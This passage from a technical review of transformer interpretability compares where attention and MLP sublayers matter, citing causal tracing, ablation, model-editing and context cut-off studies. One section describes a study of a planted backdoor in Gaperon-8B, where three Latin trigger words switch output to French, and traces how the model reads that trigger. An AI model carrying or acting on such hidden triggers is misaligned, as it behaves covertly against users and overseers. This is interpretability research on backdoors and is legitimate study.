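where a₁ is the attention output of the first layer. Every later MLP thus gets a direct copy of what the first attention sublayer wrote, and the output of its own layer's attention reaches only the layers above. FAL had lower perplexity than the standard GPT design, and a variant that kept the ordinary connection and added the first attention output did better still.

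A model can therefore learn to work without each layer's MLP immediately processing what that layer's attention gathers. The good results also suggest that what the first attention sublayer gathers is useful throughout the model. It is less certain that an ordinary GPT-2 uses it that way, because FAL's MLPs had the extra input throughout training and could learn to rely on it.

### Why removal can mislead

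Removing a part can hide its importance when other components compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Removal can also exaggerate a part's importance, because the later layers then receive inputs unlike those in training and may fail for reasons that have little to do with the missing information. This exaggeration is worst at the start of the model, where all the other layers are downstream.

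Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of the seven major open-source models they examined.

The measured effect of deleting a layer can depend on how the next layer responds. Suppose layer 8 adds 5 in some direction and layer 9 then adds −4, for a total of 1. If layer 9 adds −4 only in response to layer 8's output, deleting layer 8 also removes the correction, so the total becomes 0, a change of only 1. If layer 9 adds −4 regardless of its input, the total becomes −4, a change of 5.

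A gentler intervention leaves every sublayer in place and changes only what it can read. Javadov (2026) did this in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, using block attention residuals, an unusual architecture that Chen and colleagues introduced the same year. Instead of the plain running sum, each sublayer reads a weighted mixture of the embedding, summaries of earlier blocks of layers, and the block in progress. The model learns the mixture weights in training. They apply to states from different depths and are separate from the attention weights between tokens.

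The model had 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Javadov gave it 200 artificial prompts, each with a short list of keys and values followed by one of the keys, and had it choose the matching value from four candidates. It got 54% right. Javadov then cut off one source for either attention or the MLPs in one third of the layers, and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. The table gives the drop in the log-probability of the right answer. Cutting off a fourth source, the most recently completed block, made almost no difference anywhere.

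| Source cut off | Sublayer | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Attention | 0.140 | −0.003 | 0.000 |
| Embedding | MLP | 6.381 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Block in progress | Attention | 2.321 | −0.120 | 0.085 |
| Block in progress | MLP | 1.122 | 0.494 | 0.116 |
| Older blocks | Attention | 0.076 | −0.079 | 1.729 |
| Older blocks | MLP | 0.005 | 0.018 | −0.202 |

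The 6.381 shows how heavily the early MLPs depend on the embedding as an input, since they were still running when the damage occurred. It doesn't prove that MLPs dominate early processing, and deleting them might do more or less damage. In the middle third, attention could still fetch information from other tokens, though from a slightly different mixture of depths, so the zeros there don't prove that attention does nothing.

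The early numbers are probably also inflated. The first sublayers have only two sources to mix, the embedding and the block in progress, so cutting off one leaves only the other. Sublayers in the middle of the model have several more sources, and when one is cut off, the rest may hold much the same information. These results all come from one small model on one artificial task.

Javadov clearly shows that a large weight needn't mean a large effect. Attention sublayers put the most weight on older blocks (37%), and cutting these off at all depths worsened performance by 1.9. MLPs put only 23% of their weight on the embedding, but cutting it off worsened performance by 6.4.

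### Training models with an uneven layout

Training a model without the sublayer from the start avoids some of these problems. Its layers then receive the same kind of input in training and in testing, so nothing breaks merely because the input is unfamiliar. But this experiment shows where a model needs attention or MLPs when it could adapt to the missing sublayer during training, which isn't necessarily where an ordinary model uses them.

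*Improving Transformer Models by Reordering Their Sublayers* (Press, Smith and Levy, 2019) describes "sandwich" models, which have the same sublayers as a standard transformer but with more attention low in the stack and more MLPs high up. Lad and colleagues (2024) cited this work as pointing to the same transition from attention to MLP that they saw in output norms.

Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained Llama-style models with attention in every layer but MLPs in only some. They widened the remaining MLPs to keep the total number of parameters the same. The layers with MLPs were consecutive, sat at the start, middle or end of the model, and made up between 10% and 90% of all layers.

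Concentrating the MLPs in 10% or 30% of the layers generally made the models worse, but many did slightly better than the standard layout when the MLPs were spread over 70% or 90%. Ikeda and colleagues favour putting the MLPs in the middle 70% of layers, which in a 40-layer model leaves the first six and last six layers without one. The percentages below are average improvements over the standard layout, across six tests for the smaller models and eight for the largest.

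| Model | Middle 70% | Best layout tested |
|---|---|---|
| 285M parameters, 12 layers | +3.78% | Last 90%: +4.72% |
| 570M parameters, 24 layers | +1.81% | Middle 70% |
| 570M parameters, 40 layers | +3.36% | First 90%: +3.41% |
| 1.2B parameters, 40 layers | +1.29% | Middle 70% (of three tested) |

The paper describes the middle 70% as consistently the best choice, which overstates these results. That layout ranked third in the smallest model and second in one of the medium models. It does well at every size, but so do some layouts that keep nearly all the MLPs at one end, and the ranking changes from model to model.

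Removing early MLPs did little harm. In the 12-layer model, the best layout had none in the first two layers. At 1.2B parameters, a model with no MLPs in its first 12 layers scored 0.52% above the standard layout on average, although its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 1.7% worse. A model with none in its last 12 layers scored 0.69% above the standard layout. If early MLPs did something that later MLPs can't, removing all of them from the first 12 layers ought to hurt performance.

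This is also the most informative evidence here on the first MLP, and it suggests that a model can do without that layer. It doesn't show the effect of removing the first MLP from a finished GPT-2 or Llama, where every other layer was trained with its output. The comparison with the first attention sublayer is also uneven. Kim and colleagues removed attention from a finished model, while Ikeda and colleagues let theirs adapt to the missing MLP, which nearly always makes a removal look less harmful.

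Ikeda and colleagues also computed an importance score for the MLP in each layer. The scores are above average in layers 3–10 of 12, 7–18 of 24 and 5–28 of 40, but some of this peak around the middle would appear even if position made no difference. To score a layer, they took each layout in which it had no MLP, divided that layout's loss equally among all the layers without MLPs, and averaged the results. In the 40-layer model, every layout with MLPs in at least 70% of the layers has them in layers 13–28. Those layers' scores therefore come only from layouts with MLPs in half the layers or fewer, which tended to do badly wherever the MLPs were. The first and last layers are also scored on layouts that did well, which lowers their scores.

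### Doing without attention in the upper layers

Removing attention has more practical appeal than removing MLPs, because attention takes a lot of compute and memory on long texts. The model must compare each token with all the tokens before it and keep their keys and values in memory.

One approach is to prune a trained model. *SHISHULM* (Kumar and Srinivasan, 2025) reviews pruning methods, many of which remove whole layers. A common method compares the vectors entering and leaving each layer, then drops the layers where the two are most similar. In Llama-style models, these are mostly late layers. *SHISHULM* also cites evidence that attention sublayers near the top are especially redundant, including findings by Artzy and Schwartz that disturbing the top 30–50% of layers hardly hurts performance.

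However, the similarity criterion tends to rate late layers as redundant even when their updates are as long as those of earlier layers. The stream grows with depth, so an update of the same length changes its direction less. If an update is at right angles to the stream, the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output is about 0.96 when the update is 30% as long as the stream, and about 0.995 when it is 10% as long. Methods that remove a layer and measure perplexity don't have this bias, though self-repair can still distort their results. Pruned models also often need further training to recover, so their final quality partly reflects that training.

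Kumar and Srinivasan trained small models from scratch with attention missing from the top layers, instead of pruning it from trained models. They started from the MobileLLM family and removed attention in steps of five layers. This raised perplexity, but adding a few MLPs at the top to restore the parameter count eliminated the increase, as long as about half the attention sublayers or more remained. They settled on keeping attention in the lower two-thirds of the layers.

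They trained models with that layout, which they call ShishuLM, at five sizes from 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens each. Perplexity is within 0.13 of the standard model's at every size, and is lower at three sizes, equal at one and higher at one. Average scores on question-answering and common-sense tests are slightly higher, although most of the smallest model's gain comes from a single set of yes/no questions.

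The extra MLPs can't have replaced attention in moving information between tokens. Either the top attention sublayers moved little information that the model needed, or the lower ones learned to move it earlier. A variant in which pairs of MLPs share weights supports the idea that extra processing steps, more than extra parameters, made up for the lost attention. At the largest size, this variant has 1.3 billion parameters instead of 1.55 billion, and its perplexity is 10.75, compared with 10.67 for the standard model.

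ShishuLM fits the common view that attention contributes most before the last layers. It is weak evidence about a peak in the middle, because keeping the lower two-thirds of the attention sublayers keeps nearly all of those in the middle half of the model. The more interesting result is that quality fell when less than half the attention remained. At that point the cuts had reached the middle layers from above, and extra MLPs no longer made up for them. Attention in the middle layers may do something the rest of the model can't take over, or the model may just have had too little attention left. Testing a model with attention at the bottom and top but not in the middle would help to separate these explanations.

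## Factual recall: MLPs at the subject, then attention at the last word

Research on factual recall can help show what the middle attention sublayers are for, which perplexity can't do because it averages over every kind of text. Researchers take a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and trace how the answer reaches the end of the prompt. Two papers, from 2022 and 2023, established the usual account, in which MLPs look up facts about the subject and attention later carries the right one to the last word. This work is an influential source of the "MLP first, attention later" picture, and *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) still uses an idealised version of it to explain factual recall.

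### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a kind of activation patching that runs the model three times on one prompt. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is "Beats Music", the relation is "is owned by" and the answer is "Apple". The three runs would go like this:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save all its internal states.
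2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Beats Music". The model loses some of the information about which company the prompt concerns, and the probability of "Apple" falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved state, for example the residual stream at "Music" in layer 15. Everything after that point runs as usual.

The importance of the restored state is the probability that it recovers:

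recovery = P(answer with noise and the restored state) − P(answer with noise only)

Meng and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 XL with 1,000 facts that the model predicted correctly. They number its 48 layers from 0. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring the stream at the last token of the subject raised the corrupted run's probability most at layer 15, by 8.7 percentage points. An appendix gives a smaller increase of about 6.5 points at the same layer.

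The researchers also restored attention outputs and MLP outputs separately. Restoring a single output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time. MLP outputs mattered most at the last subject token, where a window centred on layer 17 recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for attention outputs at that token. The effect of attention outputs peaked at the last word of the prompt, where a window centred on layer 32 recovered about 8.0 points.

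Attention's peak is thus slightly higher than the MLPs' peak, but the two figures aren't each layer type's share of the recall. If MLPs write "Apple" into the vector at "Music" and attention later carries it to "by", restoring either set of outputs repairs the same two-step process.

The researchers also tested whether the MLPs do anything essential at the subject. They restored the stream at the last subject token as before, but froze the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. Restoring a state from the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring one from a higher layer helped almost as much as before. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such change. Middle-layer MLPs apparently still have to process the name even when its representation is clean. However, the MLPs computed the frozen outputs from a noisy name, so those outputs may also push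 the model towards a wrong answer.

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs recognise the subject and add memorised facts about it to the stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the accumulated information to the last token.

Individual prompts don't always fit this pattern. When the model recalls who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", and the information seems to pass through attention at "Media". The pattern also varies between models. GPT-J (28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (44 layers) have the same two sites, but attention in the first layers matters more at the last subject token than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggest that these models may store more facts in attention, or may have fewer layers in which to gather the parts of a name.

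### The "early site" is in the middle layers

Meng and colleagues call the MLP peak the "early site", but its whole window lies in the middle half of the model, as does most of the attention window. The MLP window is centred on layer 17 and covers layers 13–22, or about 27% to 48% of the model's depth. The attention window is centred on layer 32 and covers layers 28–37, or about 58% to 79%.

The MLP site also comes before the attention step in the chain of events that leads to the answer, and it is at an earlier token. A plot averaged over all tokens would mix the MLPs at "Music" with those at "by" and might not show this sequence.

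The peaks also don't show how the two sublayers compare across the whole prompt. Attention may still be important at other tokens around layer 17, where the MLP effect at "Music" is large, and MLPs may still contribute at "by" around layer 32, where the attention effect is large.

Causal tracing therefore supports the claim that attention matters more in the middle layers, at least for facts and at the last token. It gives much less support to the claim that MLPs dominate the first layers. It also fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that attention in Llama 3.1 70B rarely fetches what layers in the second half of the model have written at earlier tokens. In GPT-2 XL, attention in the second half seems to fetch what MLPs wrote in the first half.

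### How the answer gets from "Music" to "by"

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) divides recall into three steps. In the paper's example, "Beats Music is owned by", MLPs first add many things associated with the company to the vector at "Music". Information about the relation then reaches the last token, "by", whose vector comes to represent, roughly, that an owner should come next. Finally, attention heads at "by" pick out "Apple" from the associations in the vector at "Music".

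They tested this account on a 48-layer GPT-2 with 1,209 prompts and on the 28-layer GPT-J with 1,199, using only prompts the model answered correctly. To find when information moves, they used attention knockout, which needs no noise. They stopped the last token from attending to chosen tokens in a window of neighbouring layers, 9 in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J, and measured how much the answer's probability fell.

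In both models, blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens cut it by 35–45%, and this loss peaked in earlier layers. It peaked earlier whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt, so word order alone doesn't explain the difference.

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that when they block attention in a window of layers, information may already have crossed between the tokens in an earlier layer. The losses can therefore miss some of what attention carries, but a large loss is still good evidence that attention in those layers brings information the model needs.

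To see what the last subject token holds, they applied the logit lens and counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens include "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The average share of related tokens rises with depth to nearly 50%. Averaging the subject's token embeddings gives only 4.1% in GPT-2, so the model must add most of these associations as it processes the name.

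To find where the related tokens come from, they set the outputs of either the MLP or the attention sublayers to zero at the last subject token for ten consecutive layers. Zeroing early MLP outputs cut the share of related tokens at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

This is stronger evidence for early MLPs than causal tracing provides, and Geva and colleagues emphasise that the MLPs they found to play a role are lower than those identified in earlier work. But the measure counts any word associated with the subject, whether or not it answers the question. Removing a ten-layer window at the bottom of the model also removes the first MLP, so some of the 88% may reflect damage to the conversion that Lad and colleagues attribute to the first layer, rather than lost facts.

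To study the last step, extraction, the researchers converted the attention output at the last token into vocabulary scores at each layer and checked whether the top-scoring token was the model's final answer. It was in at least one layer for 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. When the last token could attend only to itself and the last subject token, the attention figure fell to 44.4%, which suggests that much of the necessary information is at those two tokens.

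Attention also seems to do more than copy the most prominent association. When attention extracted an answer, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the vector at the subject. In the example, "Apple" might rank far down at "Music" but first in what attention writes at "by".

Some facts may also be stored in attention's own weights. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extractions and 39.3% of GPT-J's, at least one head's weights mapped a subject token to the answer, meaning the answer ranked among the top ten tokens. The test is approximate because it applies a head's value and output matrices to plain embeddings, while a head in a real run reads a vector that earlier layers have changed. Still, the result suggests that the division between MLPs that store facts and attention that moves them is too simple.

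### Memorised phrases move earlier

The depth at which attention fetches information also depends on the prompt. An informal replication of causal tracing on GPT-2 XL compared factual prompts, such as "The capital city of Wales is called", with phrases that the model had probably memorised word for word. One set of these phrases contained strings such as ".co.", which the model completes with "uk", and another contained English phrases such as "From Wikipedia, the free", followed by "encyclopedia".

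The replication restored the residual stream at a single token to find the depth where restoring the noised token stopped helping and the depth where restoring the last token began to help. Attention must move the information from the noised token to the last token between those depths.

| Type of prompt | Approximate layers of transfer, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Memorised strings | 7–13 |
| Memorised English phrases | 15–22 |
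| Recalled facts | 25–35 |

The transfer is centred around layers 10–15 for memorised text and around layer 30 for facts, which is close to the attention peak that Meng and colleagues found at layer 32.

One explanation is that the model can complete ".co." directly from the tokens but must build a representation of Wales before attention can retrieve its capital. If so, a peak at layer 32 shows where attention matters for recalling facts, and other tasks may need attention much earlier.

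The comparison used only about 40 prompts, and the types of prompt differ in other ways. Factual prompts usually have more words between the subject and the end, although a few checks suggested that this distance had little effect. GPT-2 XL is also more confident about phrases it has memorised. This difference in confidence is harder to rule out as an explanation, because very familiar text tends to be both memorised and easy to predict.

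### Noise, windows and editing

The results of causal tracing depend on how researchers damage the prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that Gaussian noise gives the model inputs unlike any it saw in training. Restoring a state may then repair damage that has little to do with the fact.

Meng and colleagues tried other kinds of noise, including some that matched the average and the correlations of real token embeddings. The effects were smaller than in the main experiment but large enough for causal tracing. They found that the noise has to be fairly strong, because weaker noise barely lowers the answer's probability and leaves little to recover. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on one noise setting. The objection to noise in general still applies, since every version adds random numbers to the embeddings.

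Attention knockout is a better reply to this objection because it shows information moving from the subject in the middle-to-upper layers without corrupting the name. But it can't confirm the MLP peak. Geva and colleagues tested the MLPs by zeroing their outputs, which may also give later layers inputs unlike those they received in training.

Another problem with the ten-layer windows is that restoring several layers together can have a larger effect than their separate effects would suggest, partly because it stops corrupted information from spreading between them. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* therefore recommends testing single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small. GPT-2 XL meets that condition, since restoring single outputs did almost nothing. But a peak at layer 17 then means that a group of MLPs around that depth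 matters together, not that layer 17 itself holds the fact.

Meng and colleagues offered a second kind of evidence by editing the model. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that maps a key vector to a value vector. The key k represents the subject, and the researchers optimise a value v that makes the model give a new answer. They then make the smallest change to W, weighted to protect its other stored associations, such that

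W_new k = v

For instance, to teach the model that Beats Music belongs to another company, ROME would compute k from the vector at "Music" and choose v to make the new owner's name the likely answer.

The edited GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer to the true one for almost all of 7,500 counterfactual statements and for 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, it preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. Edits at the last subject token generalised best around layer 18, close to the MLP peak in causal tracing. The paper took this as confirmation that the MLPs there store the facts.

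*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) challenges that inference. It reports that causal tracing doesn't predict where editing works, and that editing can succeed in layers other than those where tracing locates the fact. A successful edit at the traced layer therefore doesn't show that the layer was necessary or the best one to edit.

The residual stream makes this result less surprising. Attention at "by" reads the vector at "Music" around layer 32. An edited MLP at layer 5, 17 or 25 could write a strong new answer into that vector, and the answer would reach "by" as long as no later layer cancelled it. An edit can therefore change the model's answer without changing the weights that originally stored the fact.

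Under this reply, causal tracing still describes where information is during a run, but ROME supports the storage claim much less than it seemed to. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit in one of them is weak evidence of where the original fact is.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, propose another explanation for the mismatch. They looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can give the right answer. For example, the right answer to their prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" is "German".

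They first found the earliest layer after which the subject's vector needs no further processing, by copying the vector from one layer into all later layers at the subject's tokens and checking whether the model still answered "German". They then tried to skip layers before that point. They inserted vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates in the skipped layers, so that any information leaking from those layers would favour "English". This method avoids random noise and long windows of restored outputs.

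In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the necessary processing usually ended in the early-to-middle layers. It took several layers, often with gaps between them, and most facts had at least one backup route through deeper layers. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds when it changes a necessary stage of this processing, which may not be where the model stores the fact. Their test keeps or skips whole layers, so it supports the timing of the usual account but can't show that MLPs do this processing.

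### Newer models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models, with 100 correctly answered facts. The main results cover GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a 1.5B DeepSeek model built on Qwen. In GPT-2 XL and Llama, early MLPs at the last subject token had a large effect, as the usual account predicts. In Qwen and the DeepSeek model, the large effect came instead from attention in the earliest layers, concentrated in the fourth of 28.

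The freezing test gave a different result. Freezing the early MLPs in GPT-2 XL and Llama greatly reduced the recovery, but freezing early attention in the two Qwen-based models had little effect. Choe and colleagues concluded that freezing didn't suppress attention properly, so they instead zeroed the outputs of five layers at a time. This again suggested that early attention was important.

They interpret this as evidence that Qwen-based models store facts in early attention. All three results could also be explained by early attention assembling the company's name, in which case later MLPs may still look up the fact. Attention has to bring information from "Beats" to "Music" before the model can identify the company. Restoring clean attention outputs would supply the full name to a corrupted run, and zeroing them would prevent the model from assembling it. Freezing attention could do little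 harm if the restored stream already contained the name.

The difference from Llama would still be interesting on that reading, because Qwen's attention would assemble names in fewer layers. The difference counts against a general rule that MLPs matter most in early layers, but it is weak evidence that Qwen stores facts in attention. The DeepSeek model adds little independent support, since it comes from the same family.

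Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, compared the two sublayers by ablation in larger models. They set the outputs of seven neighbouring layers to zero and measured the fall in the log-probability of correct answers to trivia questions. The strongest MLP windows were layers 12–18 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and layers 20–26 in Mistral 7B, although the effect in Qwen was more spread out. The comparison between sublayers came out as follows:

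| Outputs set to zero | Fall in log-probability of the answer | Extra effect on factual tokens over function words |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 9.588 | 9.851 |
| Attention | 3.859 | 7.055 |
| Both | 8.437 | 9.815 |

MLPs have the larger effect in both columns, but the gap is much smaller in the second. Removing both sublayers did less damage than removing the MLPs alone, which suggests that the scores don't simply measure how much factual information each sublayer supplies. When only the MLPs are removed, attention may read distorted vectors and spread the distortion to other tokens.

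The size of the MLP effect is also hard to interpret. If the logarithms are natural, a fall of 9.588 divides the probability by nearly 15,000, which could mean that the model has partly broken down. Function words such as "the" were hardly affected, so the damage isn't uniform, but these words are often easy to predict from their neighbours.

Ryu and colleagues left layers 0–7 out of their search, reasoning that these mostly refine token embeddings in context. Their comparison therefore supports a strong role for MLPs from layer 8 upwards, including the middle layers, but can't show whether MLPs dominate in the layers before that. It also doesn't separate MLPs at the subject from MLPs at the last word.

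MLPs can also come after attention at the end of the model. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) studied late MLP neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia that promote one particular token, and found attention heads that activate these neurons only in certain contexts. One head helps activate a neuron for "as" after phrases like "as early" or "as high", but not after "such". The head detects the context, and the MLP neuron then promotes the word. This is a different task from recalling who owns Beats Music.

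## Cutting the model off from earlier tokens

In factual recall, attention retrieves the answer in the middle-to-upper layers, but other tasks might need the context in later layers too. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) looked for the depth after which a model no longer needs the context. They changed what the current token could read from earlier tokens and varied the layer where the change began.

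### Four ways to cut off the context

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz altered the earlier tokens' vectors, or the attention that reads them, in four ways, without retraining the models:

- **Noise.** They replaced the vectors of all earlier tokens at layer k, either by shuffling each vector's coordinates or by drawing a random vector of the same length. The layers above k then ran as usual on these meaningless vectors. If the model still answers correctly, the current token must already have most of what it needs.
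- **Freezing.** They copied each earlier token's vector at layer k into all higher layers, so that x(i, ℓ) = x(i, k) for every earlier token i and every layer ℓ above k. The current token could still read the context, but only as it stood at layer k.
- **Swapping.** In "What is the capital of Italy?", they replaced the vectors at "Italy" with the vectors that "France" had at the same layer in another prompt. If the model answers "Paris", it still reads the country above that layer. If it answers "Rome", the information has already moved on.
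- **Skipping attention.** They removed the attention sublayers from layer k upwards and kept the MLPs.

A correct answer is easier to interpret than a wrong one, because either intervention can cause an error even when the model already had the information it needed. Attention may mix the random vectors into the current token's residual stream, and skipping attention also removes whatever the current token reads from itself.

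### Results by task and model

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested three 32-layer models, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B. The tasks were to name the capitals of 194 countries, answer 1,000 questions about paragraphs from the SQuAD dataset and summarise 100 news articles. All three models were poor at arithmetic, so the researchers used Llemma 7B, a model trained for maths, to test addition and subtraction of two or three single-digit numbers. The table gives the layer from which the altered model does about as well as the normal one.

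| Task and model | Freezing | Random or shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, all three models | About 15 | About 20–25 |
| SQuAD, Llama 2 7B | 18–20 | 25–27 |
| SQuAD, Yi 6B | 25 | Never |
| SQuAD, Mistral 7B | 30 | Never |
| Summaries, Llama 2 7B | 20 | Never |
| Summaries, Yi 6B | Top layers | Unclear |
| Summaries, Mistral 7B | Close, but never equal | Never |
| Arithmetic, Llemma 7B | 16 | Top 10% of layers only |

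The entry for Yi's summaries is unclear because the paper's text says Yi withstands every manipulation in its top layers, but a figure caption says no model withstands noise on this task.

On the capitals task, accuracy usually stays near chance up to a critical layer and then improves sharply. That layer ranges from 8 (freezing in Llama 2) to 25 (shuffled vectors in Yi). Swapping "Italy" for "France" changes the answer only below roughly the top third of the model. This agrees with the attention knockout results of Geva and colleagues.

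The gap between freezing and noise shows that, between about layers 15 and 20, the models still need to read the country's name or something derived from it, but a version from layer 15 is good enough. We would expect this if the model finishes building its representation of Italy by the middle layers and attention collects the answer afterwards. The later-token test by Csordás and colleagues also fits this explanation, since skipping second-half layers at earlier tokens barely affected later tokens.

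Mistral is the main exception on SQuAD. Freezing hurts it until layer 30, so nearly all its layers do something useful to the earlier tokens. The task alone can't explain this, because freezing from about layer 20 does Llama 2 little harm on the same questions and sometimes improves its results. Noise remains harmful until later layers on SQuAD and in summaries than on capitals, perhaps because the model has to keep attending to the text as it generates its answer.

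The most puzzling result is for arithmetic, where Llemma tolerates freezing from the halfway point but noise is harmless only in the top 10% of the layers. Accuracy recovers gradually as the noise is moved to higher layers, instead of jumping. The pattern is similar for problems with two and three numbers, although Llemma normally gets about 80% of the two-number problems right and only about 50% of the three-number ones. In the residual erasure test of Csordás and colleagues, erasure after the middle of Llama 3.1 8B did little harm to basic arithmetic, but that test erases one token at a time, which is a much milder change than replacing all the earlier tokens with noise.

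Skipping attention has about the same effect as shuffling on the three language tasks, but on arithmetic it leaves Llemma at chance level in all cases. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that the model has to use attention throughout because every token in a sum is critical. This explanation is incomplete if the result also holds when only the last few layers lose their attention, since random vectors do no harm there and losing the content of earlier tokens therefore can't be the cause. The model may instead need what attention reads from the current token, or the final MLPs may fail when the residual stream lacks attention's usual output.

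### An end point without a peak

These experiments can show when a model stops needing its context, but not what attention and MLPs each contribute before that point, because freezing a token stops both sublayers from updating it. If freezing "Italy" at layer 5 produces a wrong answer, this could be because later MLPs didn't add facts about Italy or because later attention layers didn't add information from the rest of the prompt.

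Cutting the model off from earlier tokens also can't show where attention peaks. Imagine one model that gathers a little context in each of its first 20 layers and another that gathers it all at layer 20. Both could fail when we cut them off at layer 15 and succeed when we cut them off at layer 21. The sudden jump in accuracy is weak evidence of a sudden transfer, because the right answer's score can rise steadily with depth while exact-match accuracy changes only when that score exceeds the best wrong answer's.

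The paper's title describes two phases, attending first and consolidating later. On the capitals task, the first phase includes much of the middle half of the model, so the result is compatible with attention mattering most in either the first layers or the middle layers.

Late attention layers may also be able to fetch information that a model normally fetches earlier. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) isolated windows of layers in Qwen3-8B and found that late attention layers can copy a name from the context without the other attention layers. The copying still depended on nearby context tokens attending to the name beforehand, even though those tokens mostly didn't store it.

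### A trigger that attention combines early

Some integration across tokens finishes well before the middle layers. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a model with 32 layers, numbered from 0. During training, its developers planted a harmless backdoor that makes the model switch from English to French when it reads three Latin words (nine tokens in total).

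Kulumba and colleagues placed the trigger at the end of English prompts and applied causal tracing to the last token's residual stream, measuring how much of the preference for French returned at each layer. The recovery follows an S-shaped curve over layers 3–7, steepest around layers 4–5. By then, the last token holds a signal that can produce the switch to French even when the other trigger tokens are still corrupted.

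Attention does this through many heads. No single head in layers 3–6 restores more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together restore 20–25%. In layers 3 and 4, the last token's attention weights concentrate on the later trigger tokens, but they peak at only 0.10–0.12. Scrambling the nine tokens eliminated both this concentration and the heads' effects. Rearranging whole words mattered less, since five of the six word orders triggered French at least 96% of the time.

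The signal then persists at the last token through layers 8–30. According to the paper, no single component adds to it in those layers, and restoring any one MLP output between layers 5 and 30 slightly reduces the preference for French. The last MLP turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect. Corrupting the last token at any layer prevents the switch.

The paper's results at layer 17 complicate this account. Restoring attention's output there recovers 22% of the effect on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across prompts. In an appendix, Kulumba and colleagues also zeroed the trigger tokens' keys and values. Doing so only in late layers had no effect, but the signal weakened as they extended the range down to layer 17. Zeroing only layer 17's attention output didn't stop the switch. On some prompts, the model may therefore read the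 trigger a second time in its middle layers.

The measured starting point also depends on the kind of corruption. Restoring the last token at layer 3 recovers 1% of the effect after random noise, but 47% when common English words replace the trigger. Random noise made the model produce garbled text in six of the ten cases the researchers inspected, so the 47% figure may be more reliable. From layer 7 onward, the two methods agree to within about three percentage points.

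The trigger favours early integration because all nine tokens are next to the point of prediction. The early heads only have to attend a few tokens back, much as they do when they join the pieces of a word. A fixed phrase also resembles the memorised strings in GPT-2 XL, where the transfer to the last token came far earlier than for recalled facts. The study therefore shows that integration can finish early, but not that it usually does.

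### Models with shared keys and values

Some models have a version of the freezing test built in. While generating text, a model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, and each attention layer normally computes its own. To save memory or computation, developers can make upper layers reuse the keys and values from a lower one. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the upper layers keep their own queries and attention weights. They can therefore still vary which parts of the context they attend to, but the content they retrieve comes from the lower layer.

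Qiao, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *SwiftKV*, adapted existing models in a way that closely matches freezing. For every layer j above a chosen layer l, they computed the prompt's keys and values from the output of layer l:

KV(j) = W_KV(j) · (output of layer l)

Each upper layer still applies its own matrix, but the prompt tokens skip everything else in those layers. The last prompt token and all generated tokens pass through the whole model. The researchers then retrained the query, key and value weights of the affected layers on about 680 million tokens, so the models had some chance to adapt.

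For the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, average accuracy fell by less than 0.5 percentage points when prompt tokens skipped 25% of the layers, and by 1–2 points when they skipped 40–50%. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell by about 7 points when they skipped 62.5%, with their states frozen after layer 12 of 32. This limit is close to the one Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found on capitals and arithmetic tasks. Qwen2.5 14B lost 7.4 points when prompt tokens skipped 50% of the layers. Qiao and colleagues suggest that its states change more between 50% and 75% of its depth, which would fit the later processing Csordás and colleagues saw in Qwen 3.

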